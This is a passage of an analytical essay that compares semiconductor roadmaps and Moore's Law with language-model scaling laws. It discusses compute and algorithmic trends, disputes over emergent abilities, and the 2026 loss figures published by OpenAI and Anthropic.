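Clock speed was the largest miss. Kahng's slides on the 2001 edition show a forecast of processor speeds doubling about every three years until 2010 and about every five years from then until 2016. Starting from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001, this gives nearly 14 gigahertz in 2010 and about 30 in 2016. Irei, writing after 2017, puts typical speeds at a little over 3 gigahertz. Heat was the reason, as the history of Dennard scaling would suggest. The edition's design group had warned that within 15 years the power of fast processors would be 25 times what their packaging could handle. The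 contributors treated this as a problem for designers, who solved it largely by giving up on higher speeds.

The forecast for wafer size depended more on economics than on physics. A larger wafer carries more chips through each processing step, and contributors to the 2001 roadmap expected the industry to move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers in about 2013. Chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS report, notes that one of Nvidia's largest processors of 2016 was made on them. During the earlier move to 300-millimetre wafers, equipment makers followed the roadmap's schedule and paid to develop tools too early, because chipmakers were slower to buy them. At the symposium, the economist David Mowery did not blame the roadmap for this, but he said that a published consensus raises costs for firms that take its dates literally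 and may also crowd out less orthodox ideas.

By the time the ITRS closed, changes in the industry had also made a single plan less useful. Memory chips had once set the pace for everyone, but by the mid-2000s the contributors were tracking different needs for phones, cars, medical devices and other markets. A new factory cost about $14 billion by 2015, according to Irei, and fewer and fewer companies could pay for one. A shared timetable helps most when many firms need the same equipment at the same time. *Looking to the Future* similarly cites the changing uses of chips as a reason for the move to the broader IRDS. The outlook had also worsened, with the red cells for memory-cell size beginning only four years ahead in the 2017 IRDS, compared with twelve in 2001.

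### What the industry knew instead of the method

The 1994 contributors described their five generations as a journey along worsening roads. According to Irei, the first two were "paved roads", where companies could pay for their own development. The next two were rough roads and footpaths, where companies, universities and governments would test several possible methods together. For the fifth, the trails did not yet exist, and most of the money for finding them would have to come from outside industry. Irei suggests the 15-year horizon was probably chosen so that its final years would include problems with no known solution.

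On this evidence, premise (2) is true for perhaps two to six years ahead, if "knew" means having candidates under test. It is false for ten or fifteen years ahead, yet Moore's Law was a good forecast over those longer periods too. The roadmaps also cannot be the whole explanation, because component counts had been growing exponentially for more than thirty years before the first roadmap.

The chip industry agreed on what to measure, first bits per memory chip and then half-pitch, and on a target and date. A resist maker and a machine maker could therefore prepare for the same year without having to trust each other's guesses. Dennard's rules also described how a smaller transistor would behave, so engineers could calculate years ahead which part would fail first, when it would fail, and how good its replacement would have to be. This let researchers start looking for a high-k insulator before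 the old one failed.

Chipmakers could not use this knowledge to predict when EUV would work, and when Dennard's rules stopped holding, the clock-speed forecasts that depended on them failed too. But it was enough for firms and governments to fund several candidate technologies at once, and density kept rising even when the favoured one was a decade late. The contrast in premise (3), that AI developers do not know their next method, is therefore weaker than it looks, because for most of the period that made Moore's Law famous, chipmakers did not know theirs more than a few years ahead. A stronger sceptical argument is that AI has no equivalent of the half-pitch or Dennard's rules, though the scaling law for a model's loss comes closest.

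## What scaling laws predict

Developers of language models use scaling laws much as chip engineers used Dennard's rules. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. The formulas have predicted loss well, but they don't predict when a given loss will be reached. Forecasting the models of 2030 also requires knowing how fast training compute will grow and methods will improve, and both are much less certain than the formulas.

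### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text, and found that loss fell along a power law as they increased the number of weights, the number of tokens or the training compute. For compute, the formula was

*L* = (*C*/*C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−0.05</sup>

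where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and on how a program divides it into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which Asterisk gives in words as a loss about 11% lower. On a graph with two logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and some of the team's lines stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude.

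This law cannot hold indefinitely, because it lets the loss fall towards zero as compute grows, and no model can predict every word a person will write next. The law also led to poor advice about how to spend compute. Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. (Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction, and about four when the program works out how to adjust the weight.) A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. The 2020 team advised spending most of any extra compute on size. According to its fit, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text.

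Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory trained more than 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had used about the same compute for 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests. The team summarised its results in a new formula:

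*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

- *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text.
- *A* and *a* describe the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. *A* sets how large it is and *a* how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
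- *B* and *b* do the same for the limited amount of text.

The 2022 paper gave *E* as 1.69, *A* as 406.4, *a* as 0.34, *B* as 410.7 and *b* as 0.28. For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so limited size adds 406.4/4,870, or 0.083, to the loss. Limited text adds 0.163 by the same method. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. For Gopher, limited size adds 0.052 and limited text adds 0.251, which gives 1.99. Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss for the same compute because its extra text lowers the loss by more than its smaller size raises it.

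Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, recovered the data points from the paper's graphs and showed that the published curve did not fit them. The DeepMind team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The published constants also contradicted the paper's best-known advice, to use about 20 tokens per weight. With those constants, the best use of Chinchilla's compute would have been a model with about 33 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per weight. Epoch AI's refitted constants (*E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *a* = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and *b* = 0.366) give about 18.

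The correction also reduces the expected gains. The table starts from Chinchilla and increases compute tenfold in each row, with the number of weights and the amount of text growing by the same factor as each other.

| Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
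| 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 5.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07 with the 2022 constants and by 0.05 with the refitted ones. A developer who planned with the 2022 constants would have overestimated the gain by more than a third.

### Small drops in loss

Ten times the compute lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.86, but 1.69 of that loss is irreducible according to the 2022 formula. The larger model therefore removes 29% of the 0.25 that is reducible, and each further tenfold increase in compute removes another 29% of what is left.

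Average loss can also hide large changes on a few tokens. Suppose one token in 200 is the result of a calculation. If a model learns to do the calculation and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, its average loss over all the text falls by only about 0.02.

Nobody knows the floor for a given body of text. *E* is an estimate from a fitted curve, and the refit raised it from 1.69 to 1.82. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 essay on the company's own loss figures, says that progress will appear to slow as models approach the floor, but that each small reduction in loss will then correspond to a larger gain in ability.

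Each equal reduction in loss also takes much more compute than the one before. With the 2022 constants, the first drop of 0.07 takes ten times Chinchilla's compute. A second drop of the same size multiplies the compute by about 35, and a third multiplies it by more than 3,000. A fourth is impossible because it would take the loss below *E*. For most of Moore's Law, chip density was not close to a comparable limit, and it kept doubling even though the research behind it became more expensive.

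### A loss predicted before the model existed

The best-known success of scaling laws came with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own code that it had kept out of the training text. Researchers used the same method to train smaller models with about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less, fitted a power law to their losses, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's actual loss fell almost exactly on the curve.

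OpenAI's extrapolation to GPT-4 covered a wider range than Moore's 1965 forecast, which extended the number of components on a chip about 1,300-fold, from 50 to 65,000. Such extrapolations also help developers plan, because if a small run shows that a recipe scales badly, they can change it before paying for the large run. But the GPT-4 result is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, and companies have little reason to publish failed predictions.

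Predicting from a scaling law depends on keeping the method the same at every size. The law's constants apply to only one training recipe, so a developer who changes the text or the network's design has to fit them again. Published constants therefore go out of date quickly, and developers now mostly rely on private ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He adds that laboratories rarely share such data.

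Outside researchers have tried to build a public method for predicting test scores directly from compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of thousands of publicly downloadable models on six benchmarks to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that 98% of models fall below. This is roughly the best score a developer can expect after the later stages of training. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, this estimate was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

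They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the curve kept moving up, so the same compute produced higher scores over time. This was a fairly easy test, because most of the periods lasted only three months and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. It shows that the relationship is stable over a few months for models of familiar size, but not that it can predict the performance of a model ten times larger than any before it.

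### From resources to dates

Moore's Law predicts the number of components on a chip from the year, whereas a scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of weights and training tokens, regardless of the date. In this respect, scaling laws are closer to Wright's law, which relates cost to total output. A scaling law predicts the same loss whether a developer uses ten times the compute next month or a decade from now.

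Chip roadmaps included dates, but forecasting progress by year from a scaling law requires separate estimates of how much compute developers will use each year and how much more their methods will get out of each operation.

OpenAI's recent figures show that the trend in loss over time can change sharply. The company published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.9 at the end of 2025 and 0.76 by November 2026, a drop that would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate.

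OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that help with the research. Some of it may be measurement error. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. thezvi doubts that this explains the whole curve, but notes that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, may also be a problem.

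Anthropic's figures suggest that at least part of the acceleration is real and not peculiar to OpenAI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's charts, gives its loss as 0.313 in March 2023, 0.279 in February 2025, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year at first, then 0.025, then 0.043. The latest rate is a little over twice the first, while OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold. (The two companies test on different text, so Anthropic's 0.225 is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.76.) The same report lists three successive Anthropic models between June 2024 and February 2025 with the same loss, 0.279, so a forecaster in early 2025 might reasonably have concluded that progress in pretraining had stalled.

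### How fast training compute grows

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than Moore's Law. Asterisk cites an Epoch AI estimate that it increased about 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 5.3-fold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of four to five times a year for leading models, and about five times a year for language models since 2020. At fivefold annual growth, compute doubles about every five months, while the number of components on a chip doubles every two years.

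Asterisk calculates training compute by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of time that the chips spend calculating. Peak speed doubles about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. If total compute grows fivefold a year, the other three factors together have to grow about 3.5-fold a year. Training already takes months, so most of that growth has to come from more chips.

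These figures describe the largest runs, which may not produce the best models. In December 2026 McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic after the 2020 study, said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these included models that advanced the state of the art. Bengio and colleagues had judged that the largest runs anywhere passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025, so a model on the fivefold trend would have used several times that amount in 2026.

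The statement surprised people partly because Anthropic had itself expected larger models. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. Outsiders had also estimated more compute. A calculation on the LessWrong page of *My picture of the present in AI* put Anthropic's Mythos at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, based on how many chips the company could have run for three months. That estimate and the statement could both be right, since McCandlish said "most" and Mythos may be an exception.

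McCandlish's statement counts only the final training run of each model, but developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and generating artificial training text. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can appear to need little compute if the count leaves out the large one. McCandlish was also arguing about regulation. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10<sup>25</sup>. But a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules, and McCandlish conceded that publishing the figure has a competitive downside, so the company had no obvious motive to understate its compute.

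### How fast methods improve

If algorithmic progress triples compute efficiency each year, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute. Researchers cannot observe this rate directly, because developers usually improve their methods and increase their compute at the same time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models. They then estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in compute. On average, each e-fold increase in compute (a factor of 2.72) added 0.168 to the capability number. Finally, they subtracted the part that compute explained from the progress of leading models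 and attributed the rest, 0.297 a year, to better algorithms. A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

The estimate is very sensitive to the middle step. The Llama 3.1 family gained only 0.12 for each e-fold of compute, which implies an annual improvement of 20 times, while the Llama 2 family gained 0.20, which implies four times. Across the three families, the plausible range is from no improvement to 50 times a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient methods, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from 2024, was about three times a year.

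All these figures rest on little data, and the method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. It also counts anything that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including better training text and better reinforcement learning. This may not matter much to a forecaster, who wants to predict total progress.

The uncertainty affects forecast dates. Forecasters often multiply the two trends to get "effective compute", the amount of compute that older methods would have needed for the same result. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes if actual compute grows fivefold a year.

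| Algorithmic improvement per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 2.0 |
| 9 times | 45 times | 1.8 |
| 50 times | 250 times | 1.3 |

The central estimates are within a year of one another, but the extremes differ by a factor of more than three. The largest correction in the history of Moore's Law, made by Moore in 1975, changed the doubling time by a factor of two.

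Recent evidence suggests that algorithms now matter more than the fivefold trend in compute implies. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for 60% or 80% of overall progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows fivefold, the algorithms' share is 53% on a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates that multiply. For a share of 80%, algorithms would need to improve more than 600-fold a year, or compute would need to grow much more slowly than fivefold. Anthropic's statement about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP points to slower growth in compute, at least at that company. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

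METR reached a compatible conclusion after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the recent acceleration in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models did not come from faster growth in training compute. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

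### What could slow the inputs

Cost is the most obvious limit on scaling. If chip prices stay level and the number of chips in a training run grows 3.5-fold each year, the cost of a run grows at the same rate. A run that costs $30 million, about what Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would cost roughly $16 billion after five years. Chipmakers could pay for their growing research effort because their sales grew, but AI developers would need their revenue to grow much faster than chipmakers' did.

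For now, leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's share could therefore grow at most tenfold. At fivefold annual growth, the company would reach that limit in about 17 months, and could then expand only as fast as the total supply. Because its rivals want the same chips, it would have to slow down sooner.

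A training run's power demand depends on how many chips it uses. In the LessWrong calculation, a site that draws 300 megawatts could complete about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months. A run ten times larger would need 3 gigawatts with the same type of chip over the same period, and each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts for all its work at the end of 2025. More efficient chips reduce the requirement, but a developer would still have to find sites and grid connections years ahead.

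Text is a different kind of limit, because developers cannot simply buy more of it. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP makes the best use of its compute with about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with about 180 trillion. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had written around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a wide margin of error. Developers also generate text with their models, but this takes compute, so a shortage of text partly becomes a need for more chips.

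The slowing of Moore's Law affects the cost of training runs more than the growth in their compute. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supply about a fifth of the fivefold annual growth in compute. If chips stopped getting faster while developers went on adding them at the present rate, compute would grow 3.5 times a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to less than seven. If the cost per transistor has stopped falling, as Asterisk claims, a dollar buys more computation only through better chip designs, such as processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Once budgets stop growing, further growth would have to come from cheaper, faster chips or better algorithms.

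Predictions of hard limits deserve the same caution as the early predictions that optical lithography had reached its limit. Before GPT-5, Asterisk noted that peak processor speed had risen 90,000-fold in twenty years, while the speed of moving data from memory had risen only 30-fold. It calculated that training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 if memory were the bottleneck and developers let the time spent moving data no more than double. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so if the largest runs passed 10<sup>26</sup> by 2025, developers exceeded that limit about five years early.

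Developers may also slow the growth of inputs on purpose. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and on keeping its models' behaviour under control. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and stay above each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. These limits would differ from the half-pitch, which chipmakers used as a target that every firm tried to reach on time. If developers adopted the limits, the date of the next large drop in loss would depend on an agreement as well as on chips and algorithms.

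## From prediction error to abilities

Developers of language models cannot calculate ability from loss the way chipmakers could calculate component density from the half-pitch. Halving the half-pitch fits about four times as many memory cells into the same area. For a fixed training recipe, researchers have predicted average test scores a modest distance ahead, but nobody has shown how to tell from the loss when a new ability will appear. Reinforcement learning has since raised capability a great deal while leaving the loss almost unchanged.

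### Sudden abilities and how tests score them

The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. On the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less. Models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

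Another test asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 scored no better than guessing, and OpenAI suggested that the cause might be the network's design, which reads text in one direction only. Google's PaLM had the same kind of design and beat guessing once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the flat results of the smaller models did not mark a limit.

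Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

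| Chance of getting each token right | Average loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, but the last stays near zero until the first reaches about 70%, then climbs steeply. The size of the test also matters. A model at 60% per token gets about one answer in 165 right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test, and its developers will conclude that it cannot do the task.

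Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. They then re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and the jump in its scores became a smooth improvement. A larger set of questions showed that even the small versions of GPT-3 did better than chance.

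Wei replied in a 2023 essay that the strict score is often the one people care about. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. Other researchers have argued that some jumps are real whatever the scoring rule. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes and found that, on some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain threshold, even with a score that gave partial credit. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that small models developed a mechanism, over a short stretch early in training, for spotting a repeated sequence and copying what had followed it the first time. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text improved sharply at that point, while the loss curve showed only a small bump.

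Schaeffer's explanation accounts well for many past jumps but is less useful for forecasting. To predict a jump from the table, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the task takes and how reliably the model performs each one, and the average loss over a large body of text doesn't provide either number.

### Predicting test scores from small models

Since then researchers have tried to forecast scores directly. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion weights and up to 350 billion tokens of text. They tested the results on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and programming. The formula they settled on was

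−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*<sup>*α*</sup>

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first subtracted what a model would get by guessing.

The ten-token example leads to the same formula. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in compute, so does −ln *Q*, which is ten times that loss. The resulting curve is S-shaped. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and a model gets 1% of the answers right. With ten times the compute it gets 10%, and with further tenfold increases it gets 31%, 56% and 75%. A model with a tenth of the original compute gets about one answer in 10,000.

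Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to their smaller runs and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The error was half a point on school science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They also modelled programming problems where a model gets several attempts and needs only one success. Larger models gained more from extra attempts, and the prediction error there was just under three points.

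These results are good within narrow limits. The largest of these models used about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 2,500 times less than 10<sup>26</sup>, and none had the later training that developers give to finished products. The extrapolation also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because their results were too noisy. That was sensible for fitting a curve, but it means the method can be used only after an ability has begun to show, so it cannot predict whether a model will acquire an ability that no smaller model has displayed.

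Many earlier forecasts worked in two stages, first predicting the loss from compute and then the test score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this compounds the errors of both stages. The method has had mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), researchers used it with a set of small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on eight tasks. On four tasks the predictions were within two points. On the other four they missed by 6.9 points on average, and scores on those tasks also swung widely between neighbouring stages of the same training run.

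On a multiple-choice test, a model with a lower loss can get a worse score. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%. A larger model gives the right option 35%, but one of the wrong ones 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 1.05 instead of 1.20, but it chooses the wrong one. Over thousands of questions, many such changes cancel out, which is one reason averages are easier to predict than results on single tasks.

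OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4. Its researchers predicted the model's loss, and they used models with about a thousandth of its compute to predict its average performance on a set of short programming problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also describes a task in which models judged whether a bet had been a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have given the wrong prediction.

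### Scores of finished models

The models people use have gone through reinforcement learning and other later training, so the study by Zhang and colleagues is closer to what a forecaster needs. It covers about 7,000 versions of publicly downloadable models, of which the researchers tested more than 2,000 themselves.

Curves fitted to older models were meant to lie above 98% of newer models' scores, and on four of the six benchmarks they came within two points of that target. But a curve drawn far too high would lie above every score and still miss the target by only two points, so this result mainly shows that few newer models beat the old curve. A second measure, which also accounts for how far the scores lie from the curve, stayed steady on the same four benchmarks and makes the finding more convincing. Using compute improved the predictions only moderately. Averaged over all six benchmarks,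 the curves missed the target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a baseline that predicted the same score for every model regardless of compute.

How much later training adds depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to Massive Multitask Language Understanding that mostly tests knowledge, base models already scored close to the best finished models. On hard mathematics and following instructions, they scored far below them. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the best score a model with 13 billion weights could reach rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between 2022 and 2026, and from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test. Some of the increase may have come from training on much more text rather than from better methods. Still, a curve fitted to the 2022 scores would have been very wrong for mathematics and less wrong for knowledge.

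The researchers also reduced the benchmark scores to a few underlying factors, three of which explained about 95% of the differences between models. Only the first rose clearly with compute. More compute seems to improve general ability, while the strengths that distinguish models of the same size seem to have other causes.

### The abilities that came with lower loss at OpenAI

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and described what its models could do at each level of loss. The perplexities in this table assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

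| Loss on OpenAI's own code | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |

Small differences in loss accumulate over a long answer. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model gives the correct next token a 16% higher probability, on geometric average. Over ten tokens, the correct text becomes 4.5 times as likely.

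OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year before one of them, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve them in quick succession. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

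Schaeffer's argument may explain part of the suddenness. A proof earns no partial credit and can have many steps. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete about one proof in 170. At 99% per step, it will complete more than one in three. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true relationship is less simple. OpenAI's researchers would have seen almost no results for a year and then many, even if the model's reliability had improved smoothly. But they could not have known beforehand which loss corresponded to 99% per step.

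Even a forecaster who accepted the range from 0.70 to 0.68 would have trouble predicting when a model will reach it. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, according to 机器之心. Reaching 0.70 would take about eleven weeks at the rate of decline since early 2026, but almost a year and a half at the rate of the preceding years.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers train on different mixtures of text and test on different text, which makes it hard to compare companies. Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It misses advances outside pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which raises capability drastically without reducing the loss. And nobody knows how low the loss can go. But he argues that loss stays informative for longer than any benchmark. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 left little room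 for improvement by the time of GPT-4, and most of today's tests would have been useless for those earlier models.

thezvi accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together but doubts that this proves a causal link, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. He also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. On OpenAI's own measure, most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from something other than better pretraining.

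### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, published on 4 December 2026, starts from that third weakness. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on RL. To show how much this leaves out, he set each model's loss beside its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The figures below are from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* has the same figures for the first seven models, apart from rounding.

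| Model | Loss on its own company's test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
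| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. Epoch AI puts the recent pace of the best models at 14 points a year, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability, so ranking models by loss would put these two in the wrong order. Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores for the two reasoning models, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

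This is because the loss test has the base model predict each token of other people's text without first writing anything of its own. Asked for 17 × 24 under these conditions, a model has to produce 408 at once. After RL, it can write down that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 and then add them, and each of these steps is much easier than the whole problem. Writing out the steps doesn't change how well the base model predicts text.

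Pachocki already answers this in his essay, where he describes RL as a way of drawing out abilities that a model gained in pretraining. He says that GPT-4's skill at step-by-step reasoning led OpenAI to build reasoning models. Even if he is right, a forecaster would need to know how much ability RL could draw out of a model with a given loss. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, nobody could have predicted from its loss of 0.904 that a model with practically the same loss would score 149 eleven months later.

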